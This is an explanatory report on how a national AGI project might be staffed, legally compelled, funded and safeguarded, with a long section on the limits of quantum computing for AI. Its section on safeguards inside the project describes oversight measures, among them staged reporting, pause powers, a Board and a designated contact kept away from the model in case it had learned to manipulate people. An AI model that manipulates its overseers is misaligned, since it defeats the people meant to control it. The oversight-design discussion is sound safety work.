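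Groves had recruiting advantages that a modern director would lack. Refugee scientists feared a German bomb and wanted to help, and no rival employer was offering them a fortune. Los Alamos paid academics roughly what their universities had paid. In 2026 the ordinary federal pay scale tops out just under $200,000 a year. In 2025 Meta offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years, according to the *New York Times*. That is more than 300 times as much per year, though few researchers get such offers.

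Contractors can pay more than the government does. On many contracts the government reimburses salaries only up to about $670,000, but it can make exceptions for scarce scientists. It could also pay companies for the work and leave researchers in their present jobs, where they would keep their shares. This makes a joint venture much easier to staff than a government laboratory.

The Constitution forbids forced labour, so the government could not order researchers to join unless Congress restored the military draft, which ended in 1973. Even then, drafted researchers could work slowly or keep good ideas to themselves, and their supervisors might not notice.

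### Can AI replace some of the researchers?

A project would need fewer people if AI did more of the research. In February 2025, employees of frontier labs told Harris and Harris that AI was writing as much as half of their labs' code, and that they expected it to write 75 per cent by the end of the year. Anthropic later reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026.

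Code is a poor measure of research, though, because much of it is routine and people still decide what to write. In September Anthropic published a better measure, estimating that Claude, under human supervision, "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic based these estimates on ratings by its own models.

OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still set the company's research priorities and had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

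Sayash Kapoor and others have long warned that benchmark scores are a poor measure of open-ended work, and there are still few outside tests of research ability. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both sets of results. Two cases are weak evidence, and labs have since released stronger models, but the study suggests that AI will replace engineers before it replaces the people who can judge whether a result is worth anything.

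If AI did 26 per cent of the work with no human help, a team of 1,000 could shrink to 740. AI would have to do 90 per cent for the team to shrink to 100, a size that would make secrecy and clearances far simpler. Each person left would matter more, because they would direct a larger share of the project.

The government would also need access to the AI that does the research. The labs own the best systems, and in 2026 the Pentagon was removing one of these systems, Claude, from its networks.

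### What rival companies know

Frontier labs publish little about how they train their models. An outsider doesn't know which data they removed, how they built the tasks a model practises on, how they restart a run after hardware fails, or which of their experiments failed. Some of this knowledge is in code and documents, but the rest is experience, such as recognising from a graph that a run will go wrong in three days.

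Engineers can lose know-how without realising they had it. In the 2000s, American weapons engineers tried to remake Fogbank, a secret material used in a nuclear warhead, after the original plant had closed. Their first batches failed even though they had the old instructions. They eventually found that modern cleaning methods were removing an impurity from one ingredient. The original process had depended on that impurity, though the first makers hadn't known it.

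Officials running a national project would therefore want whole teams along with their files. They would have to choose between incompatible software, chips and methods, and between managers who had spent years competing. A former researcher quoted by Harris and Harris said the government "doesn't really know what's going on in the labs", so officials would start with little idea of whose methods were best.

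Google's merger of its two main AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, gives some idea of how long this would take. Google announced the merger in April 2023 and released the first Gemini model about eight months later. Both groups already belonged to Google and used its chips, so rival companies would probably take longer. Building a new team is slower still. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with about a dozen experienced researchers, and the company took nearly two years to release Grok 3, its first model to compete with the best.

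A delay like Google's could cancel most of the benefit of pooling chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone was on course to match the five leading labs' combined chip total in about eleven months. If the merger stopped useful research for eight months, the project would be only about three months ahead of where OpenAI would have been. The project could avoid some of the delay by letting one lab continue with its methods and moving the others' staff over gradually, but the companies that lost their programmes would have good reason to object.

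### What the Defense Production Act allows

The main American law for directing private industry is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, sorts the act's powers by how far they reach. The government routinely uses the act to make suppliers fill its orders before those of other customers. The DX rating that the Commission recommended is one such use, and its legality is well established.

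The act also lets the president make a company accept a contract, and lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he considers necessary for national defence. During the Korean War, officials used the allocation power to ration metals such as copper and aluminium. The government has barely used that power since, so nobody knows how far courts would let a president use it for AI.

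The government's power to compel a company depends largely on whether it wants something the company already sells. The regulations normally let a firm reject an order for an item it does not supply, although the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court, argues that if Congress had meant companies to make new products on command, it would have said so clearly. Courts have also become reluctant to find sweeping powers in vague laws. By this reasoning, an order for a cloud company to run the project's training job first would be fairly safe in court, but an order for a lab to build AGI would be much easier to challenge because no lab sells it.

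Before the president can control how a scarce material is distributed in the civilian market, he must find that it is essential to national defence and that the military's needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would limit these powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill 41–0. The bill might not restrain a determined president much, since he can declare a national emergency himself.

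Two other powers in the act suit a voluntary project better because neither forces a lab to take part. Officials can arrange agreements between competing companies, and companies that follow the agreements get a defence against antitrust claims. The government can also keep a reserve of business executives to call into public service.

Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it. Those powers were due to lapse on 30 September 2026, but The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) reports that a stopgap law extended them along with government funding, which runs to 11 December. In February, Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to giving the administration "tools to extort American companies", Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports. She is the senior Democrat on the Senate committee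 that oversees the act, and will probably chair the committee once her party takes control of the Senate in January.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Warren was responding to the first threat to use the act to compel a frontier lab. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he would invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company gave way by that Friday.

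Rozenshtein thinks the government would have had a reasonable case for demanding Claude without the contractual limits, because the model would have been the same and the allocation power covers the conditions on which a company supplies something. Making Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in restrictions would have been harder to defend. In 2016 a federal judge in New York refused to make Apple help investigators unlock an iPhone, though the government relied on a weaker law in that case. Anthropic could also have argued that training a model is a form of speech, a question courts have not settled.

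Hegseth never tested these arguments. By the end of the week he had apparently dropped the threat, according to Lawfare, and was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead. That label lets the government stop its contractors from using the company's products. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the military can't do without Claude and the second implies that Claude is too dangerous to buy.

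Hegseth made the designation under two laws, and courts have ruled differently on each. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as illegal retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety and blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in business.

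The Washington judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions. According to an extract in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the legal question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery. The judges considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

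Every lab trains its own models, so a later administration could use that reasoning against other labs, and even argue that the government should control the training. The judges also relied on Anthropic's stated restrictions and on tasks that Claude had refused, so the ruling would be less useful against a lab that accepted the Pentagon's terms.

The case is not over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed three major rulings since 2018 that had favoured the executive. The case concerns whom the government may refuse to buy from, and no ruling in the dispute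 has settled whether the government can force a lab to work for it.

Hegseth's threat showed how an untested power can be useful. A company that refuses an order under the Defense Production Act risks criminal penalties, so it would probably obey under protest and ask a judge to intervene within days. Executives may agree to the government's terms beforehand to avoid that. But Anthropic did not, and it was still operating as a private company nine months later.

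### Secrecy, seizure and money

The government has several ways to keep an invention secret, but none is well suited to a private AI lab. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials can forbid an inventor to publish the contents of a patent application. About 6,000 such orders were in force in the mid-2020s. A lab can avoid such an order by not applying for a patent, and most labs already keep their training methods as trade secrets.

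Officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or has paid for it. They could therefore classify work a lab did under a government contract, but not the work of a lab that took no government money. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act makes information about their design secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Congress could write a similar law for AI, but a researcher who wanted to publish would probably challenge it as a limit on free speech.

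If a company refused to cooperate, the government might try to take its property. The Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation, and in 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose. The ruling probably covers model weights and training methods. Investors value each of the leading labs at hundreds of billions of dollars, so buying one at a fair price could cost more than about $122 billion, the equivalent today of the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy. Taking a lab's property also wouldn't prevent its staff from quitting.

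A US president cannot seize a company without legal authority, even in wartime. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so, and he gave them back. President Wilson could take over the railways in 1917 because Congress had passed a law allowing it the year before.

Congress also has to vote for the money, even when a secret programme's budget is classified. Under the stopgap law, most agencies had to run on the previous year's funding, and the Pentagon usually can't start new programmes under such laws. The Pentagon has asked for about $30.4 billion for Defense Production Act programmes in 2027, a quarter of what a full sprint would cost in its peak year. The largest items the Congressional Research Service lists are for chemicals, minerals and munitions. Purchases or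 subsidies of more than $50 million to fix one industrial shortage normally need an act of Congress.

Money and legal power may not increase supply quickly. When Trump used the Defense Production Act to put $150 million into petrol and diesel production in October 2026, an energy analyst told CBS News that refineries had no spare capacity (*Trump to use the Defense Production Act*). A chip factory already running day and night would also have no spare capacity.

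### How Beijing directs its companies

China's government has fewer legal obstacles. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. The Communist Party has committees inside large private companies, and a state-backed fund took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 and gained a seat on its board. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin, and Ant could not realistically have asked a court to overrule them.

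These powers make it easier to stop a company than to make it invent something. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. Its engineers could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei staff, and went back to Nvidia chips for training, which delayed the model. Even if Beijing merged the country's labs, it would still depend on researchers who could quietly withhold effort or try to emigrate.

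### Controlling the chips instead of the companies

The US government might get most of what it wanted without owning a lab. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a project that uses the Defense Production Act to take over so much computing capacity that nobody else can train a frontier model. Under the act, officials could require cloud companies to accept the project's contracts, and could then decide who gets the remaining chips.

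The labs would keep their owners, staff and existing models. They could still sell access to those models, but they could not train successors that needed a very large cluster. Researchers who wanted to work at the frontier would have to join the project or one of its suppliers. The result would be close to nationalisation, but without a change of ownership.

How much the government would have to control depends on the size of the training runs it wanted to prevent. A company would need about 1.4 million H100 equivalents to complete 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, so officials could stop runs of that size by watching a small number of owners and sites. A run the size of Grok 4's would take only about 70,000. The country has enough chips for hundreds of clusters of that size, and a lab might also rent chips abroad. The government could therefore keep a large lead by preventing the largest runs, but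 it could not easily stop everyone else from doing advanced work.

Hastings-Woodhouse says the act's wording appears to allow such a plan, but that experts dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The plan would depend heavily on the act's allocation power, which has been little tested. The labs could also argue that the government had in effect taken their businesses and owed them compensation.

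### Safeguards inside the project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safeguards to help a centralised government AGI project avoid a catastrophe. She takes no position on whether a government should centralise AGI development.

| Safeguard | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Reporting | Technical teams warn leaders at fixed intervals, after each large increase in compute, and when a model shows a listed dangerous ability |
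| Pauses | Junior staff can halt a training run, and longer pauses need more senior approval |
| Board | Civilian experts approve or block large training runs and new uses of a model |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Auditors look for flaws in the safety work, while a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts track rivals and plan for military threats, stolen weights or a power grab inside the project |
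| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check that countries obey a treaty limiting AI |
| Automated research plan | The Board limits what AI systems may do in research and requires more oversight as they speed it up |

For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, the system American agencies use to send critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. A worker who wanted to stop a training run would contact one designated person, who would have no dealings with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. A hostile insider could use this process to sabotage the project, so a pause of more than an hour would need senior approval.

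Engineers would have to convince the Board that a model was safe before training it, again before refining it, and again before using it inside the project or giving it access to more systems. The most serious decisions would need more than a simple majority. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody yet knows how to make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause at some point.

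The Manhattan Project had a weaker version of the Board. In 1945 an Interim Committee advised the president on atomic energy, and four physicists advised the committee. Many other scientists on the project opposed using the bomb on Japan without warning, but they had no power to delay it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical experts to be full members of the AGI project's Board and Congress to make the Board's decisions binding.

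If the project relies on the Defense Production Act, a president might take control of the chips at once, but the Board would have no binding authority until Congress passed a new law. Board members would also be hard to find. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and many people who do know the subject work at the labs the project would recruit from.

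## Could quantum computers speed up the building of AGI?

The chips that Berg and Ho counted are all classical, meaning they store every bit as a definite 0 or 1. Some versions of a secret AGI project add a quantum computer, which would supposedly train the model much faster. Researchers have found ways in which a quantum computer might help a machine learn, but most of their results concern special scientific problems or depend on hardware that nobody yet knows how to build. The physicist Chad Orzel goes slightly too far when he writes, in *Quantum Is Not the Answer to AI* (2025), that quantum computing and AI have basically nothing to do with each other.

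### How a quantum computer finds an answer

A qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, can be in a combination of 0 and 1 called a superposition. Two numbers called amplitudes describe the combination, one for 0 and one for 1, and squaring the size of each gives the probability of measuring that value. Two qubits have four amplitudes, for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and *n* qubits have 2^*n*. Fifty qubits have more than 10^15, which is why classical computers struggle to simulate them.

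Measuring a quantum computer returns only one answer, at random, and destroys the rest, so the frequent popular claim that it tries every answer at once is misleading. A useful algorithm has to make the right answer likely before the measurement, which it does through interference. Each route to an answer has an amplitude, which can be negative, so two routes to the same wrong answer can cancel each other, as waves on water do. If their amplitudes are 0.5 and −0.5, they add up to zero and the machine never gives that answer. If two routes to the right answer have amplitudes of 0.5 each, they add up to 1 and the machine always gives it.

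An algorithm's designer can arrange this only if the problem has a structure that shows which routes should cancel. Factoring large numbers has such a structure, which Peter Shor used in 1994 to turn factoring into a search for the period of a repeating sequence. Interference removes nearly all the answers that don't fit the period. The gain is much smaller for problems without such structure. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm searches *S* unsorted possibilities in about √*S* steps, and theorists have proved that no quantum algorithm can do fundamentally better. Many everyday programs gain nothing. Orzel points out that a quantum computer could run a phone game, but it would go through the same steps as the phone and take far longer on each one.

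Qubits are also prone to errors, mainly because contact with their surroundings destroys their quantum behaviour, a process called decoherence. Live Science's *Quantum computers need just 10,000 qubits* puts their error rate at about one in a thousand, compared with one in a trillion for ordinary bits. Engineers therefore combine many physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit and repeatedly check the group for errors without measuring the information it holds.

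The surface code, a common error-correction scheme, makes each logical qubit from a square grid of physical qubits. *Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives* (2026) uses the simplified example of factoring a 2,048-bit number, which would break the widely used RSA-2048 encryption. The calculation needs 4,096 logical qubits. To be reliable enough, each needs a grid 27 qubits wide, which contains 27², or 729, physical qubits. The whole machine therefore needs about 3 million physical qubits, and including the ones that check for errors would roughly double that. Widening the grid is an efficient way to reduce errors because the error rate falls exponentially with the width, while the number of qubits grows only as its square.

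### Why governments pay for it

Codebreaking is the most obvious reason for a state to want a quantum computer. A large enough one could read messages protected by RSA and similar systems, including old messages the state's agencies have stored. In 2014 the *Washington Post* reported, from documents Snowden had leaked, that the National Security Agency was working on a quantum computer for this purpose as part of a research programme of about $80 million. The US standards agency has recommended phasing out vulnerable encryption after 2030, according to Jacobs in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected*.

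Armed forces also want better materials, such as lighter alloys and batteries, and a quantum computer could simulate molecules too complicated for classical computers. Quantum sensors are separate devices that measure time, gravity or magnetic fields very precisely. They could help a submarine navigate without satellites, and might also help an adversary detect one.

Intelligence and defence agencies already fund quantum research, some of it in secret, and people imagine the same agencies running a hidden AGI project. This helps explain why the popular scenario combines quantum computing and AGI, but it doesn't show that either technology needs the other. A quantum computer that can break codes could help an AGI project indirectly, by letting spies read a rival lab's messages. The rival could prevent much of this by switching to newer encryption, which runs on ordinary computers.

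US government funding for quantum research is also small by AI standards. The National Quantum Initiative Act of 2018 authorised about $1.2 billion over five years, and Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together now invest more than that in a day.

### The machines of late 2026

Two of the leading quantum computers in service, Quantinuum's Helios and IBM's Nighthawk r2, have 98 and 120 qubits respectively, according to Heffernan (2026), in *Quantum Computing in November 2026*. Physicists at the California Institute of Technology have held 6,100 atomic qubits in place with lasers, but UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days* notes that this array is not a computer ready to run such calculations.

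Quantum error correction has begun to work. In late 2024 Google reported that its Willow chip roughly halved the error rate of a logical qubit each time the engineers widened the grid of physical qubits, from three across to five, then seven. The largest grid used 101 physical qubits to make one logical qubit, which still failed about once in every 700 rounds of checking. Quantinuum's qubits are more accurate, and in 2025 the company reported making 48 logical qubits from the 98 physical qubits in its Helios computer, though with much less protection against errors than a long calculation would need.

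*Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) measures progress by the number of operations a machine can complete. Recent demonstrations that outperformed classical computers used a few thousand. The plan places the first practical uses at between a million and a billion operations, and broad uses such as chemistry and codebreaking at between a billion and a trillion. Costello (2026) reports in *Quantum computers to break our codes faster than expected* that IBM hopes to have an error-corrected system by 2029. IBM says the machine will run 100 million operations on 200 logical qubits. Quantinuum is aiming for the same year.

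Theorists have sharply reduced their estimates of how large a quantum computer would have to be to break RSA-2048. The 2019 estimate was 20 million physical qubits, according to ScienceAlert's *Encryption That Protects Your Bank Account Could Fall to a Quantum Computer*. In May 2025, Craig Gidney of Google lowered the estimate to less than a million, with a running time of less than a week, in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) estimates between 67,000 and 102,000 for qubits made of single atoms, depending on how much of the work the machine does at once.

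The lowest figure comes from the French company Alice & Bob. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates that 22,593 of the company's "cat qubits", which hardly ever flip between 0 and 1, could do it in 3.14 days. This assumes that a qubit goes 100 years without flipping. The company's best result for a single qubit is 44 minutes. If flips came about once an hour, the estimate would rise to around 45,000 qubits. Heffernan reports that the company's largest error-correction chip has 12 cat qubits.

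A quantum computer with fewer qubits is not always easier to build. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the example of Pinnacle, a design that would need fewer than 100,000 qubits but would connect each one to ten others in a layout that doesn't fit on a flat surface. Such a chip could be harder to make than a larger, simpler one.

Quantum computers have scarce inputs of their own. Those that use superconducting circuits, including Google's, IBM's and Alice & Bob's, have to be cooled to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero. Their refrigerators need helium-3, a rare form of helium that comes mostly from the decay of tritium made for nuclear weapons. In 2025 Bluefors, a Finnish company that makes these refrigerators, agreed to buy up to 10,000 litres of helium-3 a year from Interlune, an American start-up that hopes to mine it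 on the Moon. A nuclear power could reserve its own helium-3 for a national programme. Machines that use trapped ions or atoms don't need helium-3, but they require many finely controlled lasers. Neither kind uses many of the parts that AI data centres need, so a quantum project would do little to delay an AGI project or to relieve its shortages.

### The best case for quantum AI

*Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (Spiropulu and Neven, 2026) makes perhaps the most ambitious case for combining quantum computing and AI. Maria Spiropulu is a physicist at the California Institute of Technology who co-founded a quantum-networking company, and Hartmut Neven runs Google's quantum laboratory. They predict that AI will have become quantum AI by the time the field is a hundred years old. The field got its name in 1956, so that would be in the 2050s, much too late for a crash programme that began now.

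Much of Spiropulu and Neven's argument is about training data. An AI model of chemistry learns from calculated examples, but classical computers can only approximate how strongly interacting electrons behave. A quantum computer could supply accurate examples. It might also help researchers work out the shapes of proteins attached to a membrane, where existing laboratory methods often fail. Another possible use is showing how particles slow down inside fusion fuel. Spiropulu and Neven estimate that measuring the fuel directly would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars for one second of data.

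Quantum sensors could provide data too. Ordinary instruments turn a quantum signal into classical numbers and lose information. If a sensor passed the quantum state straight to a quantum computer, the computer could, for some tasks, learn from exponentially fewer examples. The tasks Spiropulu and Neven mention include searches for dark matter and new particles.

These would be important gains for science, and they could produce excellent specialised models like those the Genesis Mission is meant to train. But they have little to do with general intelligence. Training a model on accurate data about fusion fuel doesn't make it better at running a business or writing software. A new material could eventually lead to better AI chips, but manufacturers would need years to put it into production.

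Better optimisation, which means finding the best of many possible arrangements, is closer to what an AGI project needs. Engineers optimise chip layouts and delivery routes, and training a neural network is also a search for good weights. Spiropulu and Neven note that speed-ups greater than the quadratic one from Grover's algorithm exist only for very specific optimisation problems. AI labs also need only weights that make the model good enough, not the best possible ones.

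The proposal most relevant to AGI is a quantum algorithm for training neural networks. Spiropulu and Neven say that a classical data centre needs about *t* × *n*² steps to train a network on *n* examples, going through them *t* times, because the number of weights usually grows with the number of examples. The quantum algorithm would need about *n* + *t* × log *n*. With a trillion examples and one pass, that is 10^12 steps instead of 10^24. But the algorithm works only for certain kinds of network, and it needs a quantum random access memory, or QRAM, which would let the computer look up many stored entries at once in superposition. Spiropulu and Neven call large-scale QRAM "aspirational" and say that nobody yet knows how to build one that is both fast and protected against errors.

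### Getting data in and answers out

Many proposals for quantum machine learning build on an algorithm called HHL, which Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd devised in 2008 for solving *n* linear equations. A classical computer needs *n*² steps just to look at all the coefficients. HHL takes a time that grows roughly as

log *n* × κ*s*/ε

where *s* is the number of non-zero coefficients in each equation, ε is the error that the user will accept, and κ measures how sensitive the solution is to small changes in the problem. For a trillion equations, log *n* is only about 40.

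*Read the fine print* (2015), an essay by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *Nature Physics*, examines the conditions behind this formula. HHL starts with its data already in superposition. If loading the data takes about *n* steps, the exponential speed-up is lost before the calculation begins. The computer also needs quick access to the coefficients, which generally means that most of them are zero and a QRAM holds the rest. Finally, κ has to stay small, because if it grows in proportion to *n*, so does the running time.

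The other condition is that the user needs only limited information about the solution. HHL ends with a quantum state that contains the solution in its amplitudes, and a measurement reveals only a little of it. Aaronson explains in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms: Read the Fine Print* that learning one number in the solution usually means running the algorithm about *n* times. This is a particular problem for an AGI project, whose product is a file of weights. A quantum computer that had found a trillion good weights could not simply print them out. The project could leave the model inside the machine and use it only for predictions, but each prediction would need another quantum calculation.

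Even a very good quantum computer would load data slowly. *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) describes a hypothetical future machine with 10,000 logical qubits, each doing one operation every ten microseconds. It could take in a billion bits a second, one ten-thousandth of what a single Nvidia A100, a chip that went on sale in 2020, can read. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion word fragments, or about 2.6 × 10^14 bits. The A100 could read that much data in under half a minute, while the quantum computer would take three days.

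Without a QRAM, the computer would have to spend three days going through the whole dataset for every lookup, because a lookup in superposition involves every entry. An algorithm that needed a thousand lookups would take about eight years. A QRAM that contained a small processor for every entry wouldn't preserve the speed-up either because, as Aaronson notes, the same number of ordinary processors could solve the equations almost as quickly without a quantum computer.

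Some problems avoid the loading step because the computer can compute the data from a short formula. One team used HHL to calculate how smooth objects scatter radio waves, and showed that the conditions held well enough for that problem, but couldn't rule out an equally fast classical method. Frontier labs, however, train on text, images and recordings of people at work, which have no short formula.

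### Classical algorithms that caught up

In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products to customers that was exponentially faster than any known classical one. *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024) recounts that Ewin Tang set out as an undergraduate to prove that no classical algorithm could match this speedup. Instead, she found one that did and published it in *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (2018).

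The quantum algorithm relied on a special data structure that already held the customers' preferences. Tang saw that a classical computer with the same structure could pick entries at random, favoring large ones, and make good recommendations from a modest sample. Much of the apparent quantum advantage had come from assuming that the data was already stored this way. She and others then found classical versions of several more quantum learning algorithms.

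Her first algorithm was too slow to be practical. *Quantum-Inspired Machine Learning* (2023) gives its running time as proportional to 1/ε^12, where ε is the error, so halving the error would take 4,096 times as long. Later versions reduced this to 1/ε², so halving the error would take 4 times as long.

*The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase, October 2026) proves that some of the gap between quantum and classical algorithms will remain. The paper measures a problem's difficulty by a number ρ, which is larger when a matrix has many directions of similar importance. For the hardest problems it considers, a quantum computer has to consult the data about ρ times, and a classical computer almost ρ⁴ times. If ρ is 1,000, the quantum computer needs roughly a thousand lookups and the classical one needs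 a hundred billion or more.

This is the most encouraging recent result for quantum machine learning, because a fourth-power speed-up is far more useful than a quadratic one. But Chakrabarti and colleagues constructed their matrices to be hard, and there is no evidence yet that the matrices in a language model resemble them. The researchers also counted lookups rather than time, and left out the resources needed to build the memory that makes quantum lookups possible.

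### Training on a flat landscape

Researchers have also designed quantum neural networks, which are circuits with adjustable settings. The computer runs the circuit, scores the result, and changes the settings slightly to improve the score, much as a lab trains an ordinary neural network. This works only if a small change in the settings makes a noticeable difference to the score.

Training fails in many large quantum circuits. *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* (Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues, 2023) describes how the scores of nearly all settings crowd around the same average as the number of qubits grows. Physicists call this a barren plateau because training has no slope to follow. Suppose two settings of a 50-qubit circuit typically differ in score by 2^−25, or about 3 parts in 100 million. Each run gives a random result, so it would take about 10^15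 runs to see which setting was better. At 100,000 runs a second, that comparison would take more than 300 years.

Some designs avoid plateaus, but usually by confining the calculation to a small part of the space of possible quantum states. Cerezo and colleagues found that in many cases a classical computer could then simulate the calculation too, sometimes after a few initial measurements on a quantum computer. A circuit that is easy to train may therefore not need a quantum computer. They don't claim this always holds. A clever choice of starting settings might avoid the plateau without making the circuit easy to simulate, and they constructed an artificial exception themselves. *Research progress on quantum neural networks and quantum machine learning* (2026) says that exceptions of this kind have so far had no practical use in machine learning.

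Some later work is encouraging. In *Cautious optimism for deep parameterized quantum circuits*, Kempkes, Gil-Fuster and colleagues (2026) asked whether bigger quantum networks do worse on examples they have not seen. They found that errors on these examples rise as the networks grow, until there are about as many settings as training constraints, and then fall again, as in classical networks. The experiments used 8 qubits and at most 48 training examples. They considered only circuits that can be trained, so the result doesn't help with plateaus.

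### When a speed-up pays off

Even if a quantum algorithm needs fewer operations, it has to save enough of them to make up for how slowly they run. On the hypothetical quantum computer described by Hoefler and colleagues, error correction limits 16-bit arithmetic to about 10,500 operations a second, while an Nvidia A100 chip does 195 trillion. Training GPT-4 on that computer without any quantum speed-up would take about 32 trillion years.

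A break-even time shows how long a problem has to run before the quantum computer finishes first. Suppose a search has *S* possibilities and testing each one takes *M* operations. A classical computer doing *C* operations a second needs *SM*/*C* seconds. A quantum computer doing *q* operations a second needs only √*S* tests with Grover's algorithm, or √*S* × *M*/*q* seconds. The two times are equal when √*S* = *C*/*q*, and the time taken is then

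*T* = *C* × *M* / *q*²

With illustrative values of *C* = 10^13, *q* = 10^5 and *M* = 10^6, *T* is 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. The classical computer is faster on any shorter search. These values favour the quantum computer. If *C* is instead the A100's 16-bit speed and *q* is the speed of the imagined quantum machine, *T* is about 56,000 years.

Every extra classical chip increases *C* and lengthens the break-even time, provided the chips can split the search. The table applies the same reasoning to larger speed-ups. A cubic speed-up means that the classical computer needs the cube of the quantum computer's number of tests, and a quartic speed-up means that it needs the fourth power.

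| Speed-up | Break-even against one chip | Break-even against a million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 32 years | 32 million years |
| Cubic | 28 hours | 3 years |
| Quartic | 1.3 hours | 5 days |

A government could also build more quantum computers. With a million of them against a million chips, the break-even time for a quadratic speedup would return to 32 years. Faster operations would help more, because *q* is squared. If *q* rose a hundredfold, the break-even time against one chip would fall from 32 years to 28 hours. Against a million chips, it would still be more than 3,000 years, and a national project would have many millions of chips.

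Hoefler and colleagues conclude that quadratic speed-ups are not enough and that many proposals for training AI are likely dead ends. They worked at Microsoft, which is trying to build a quantum computer, so they had no obvious reason to be pessimistic. They consider chemistry, materials science and codebreaking much more promising, because those problems have exponential speed-ups and need little data. JPMorgan's quartic speed-up would pass their test for speed, but the data would still have to be loaded into the quantum computer.

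### Saving memory instead of time

*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, April 2026) is the strongest reply to the loading problem, because its method does without a QRAM. In this method, called quantum oracle sketching, the computer reads one random item of data at a time, rotates the quantum state very slightly in response, and discards the item. After enough items, the state behaves almost as if the computer could look up the whole dataset in superposition. A technique called classical shadows then extracts a small classical model that can make predictions.

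Researchers have proved that a small quantum computer can sort data into classes, or find the main pattern in it, with exponentially less memory than any classical machine that does as well on every dataset of the same kind. Unlike most claims of quantum advantage, the proof does not rest on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard. In simulations with film reviews and genetic data from single cells, the quantum method needed fewer than 60 logical qubits, while the classical methods they tested used between ten thousand and a million times as much memory.

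But it does not save time in the same way. To make *Q* lookups in a dataset of *N* entries with a total error of ε, the quantum computer needs roughly *NQ*²/ε samples. Ignoring constant factors, ten lookups in a billion entries with an error of 10 per cent would need 10^12 samples, which would take about four months at ten microseconds each. A phone could store the billion entries. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical computer with enough memory may be faster in practice.

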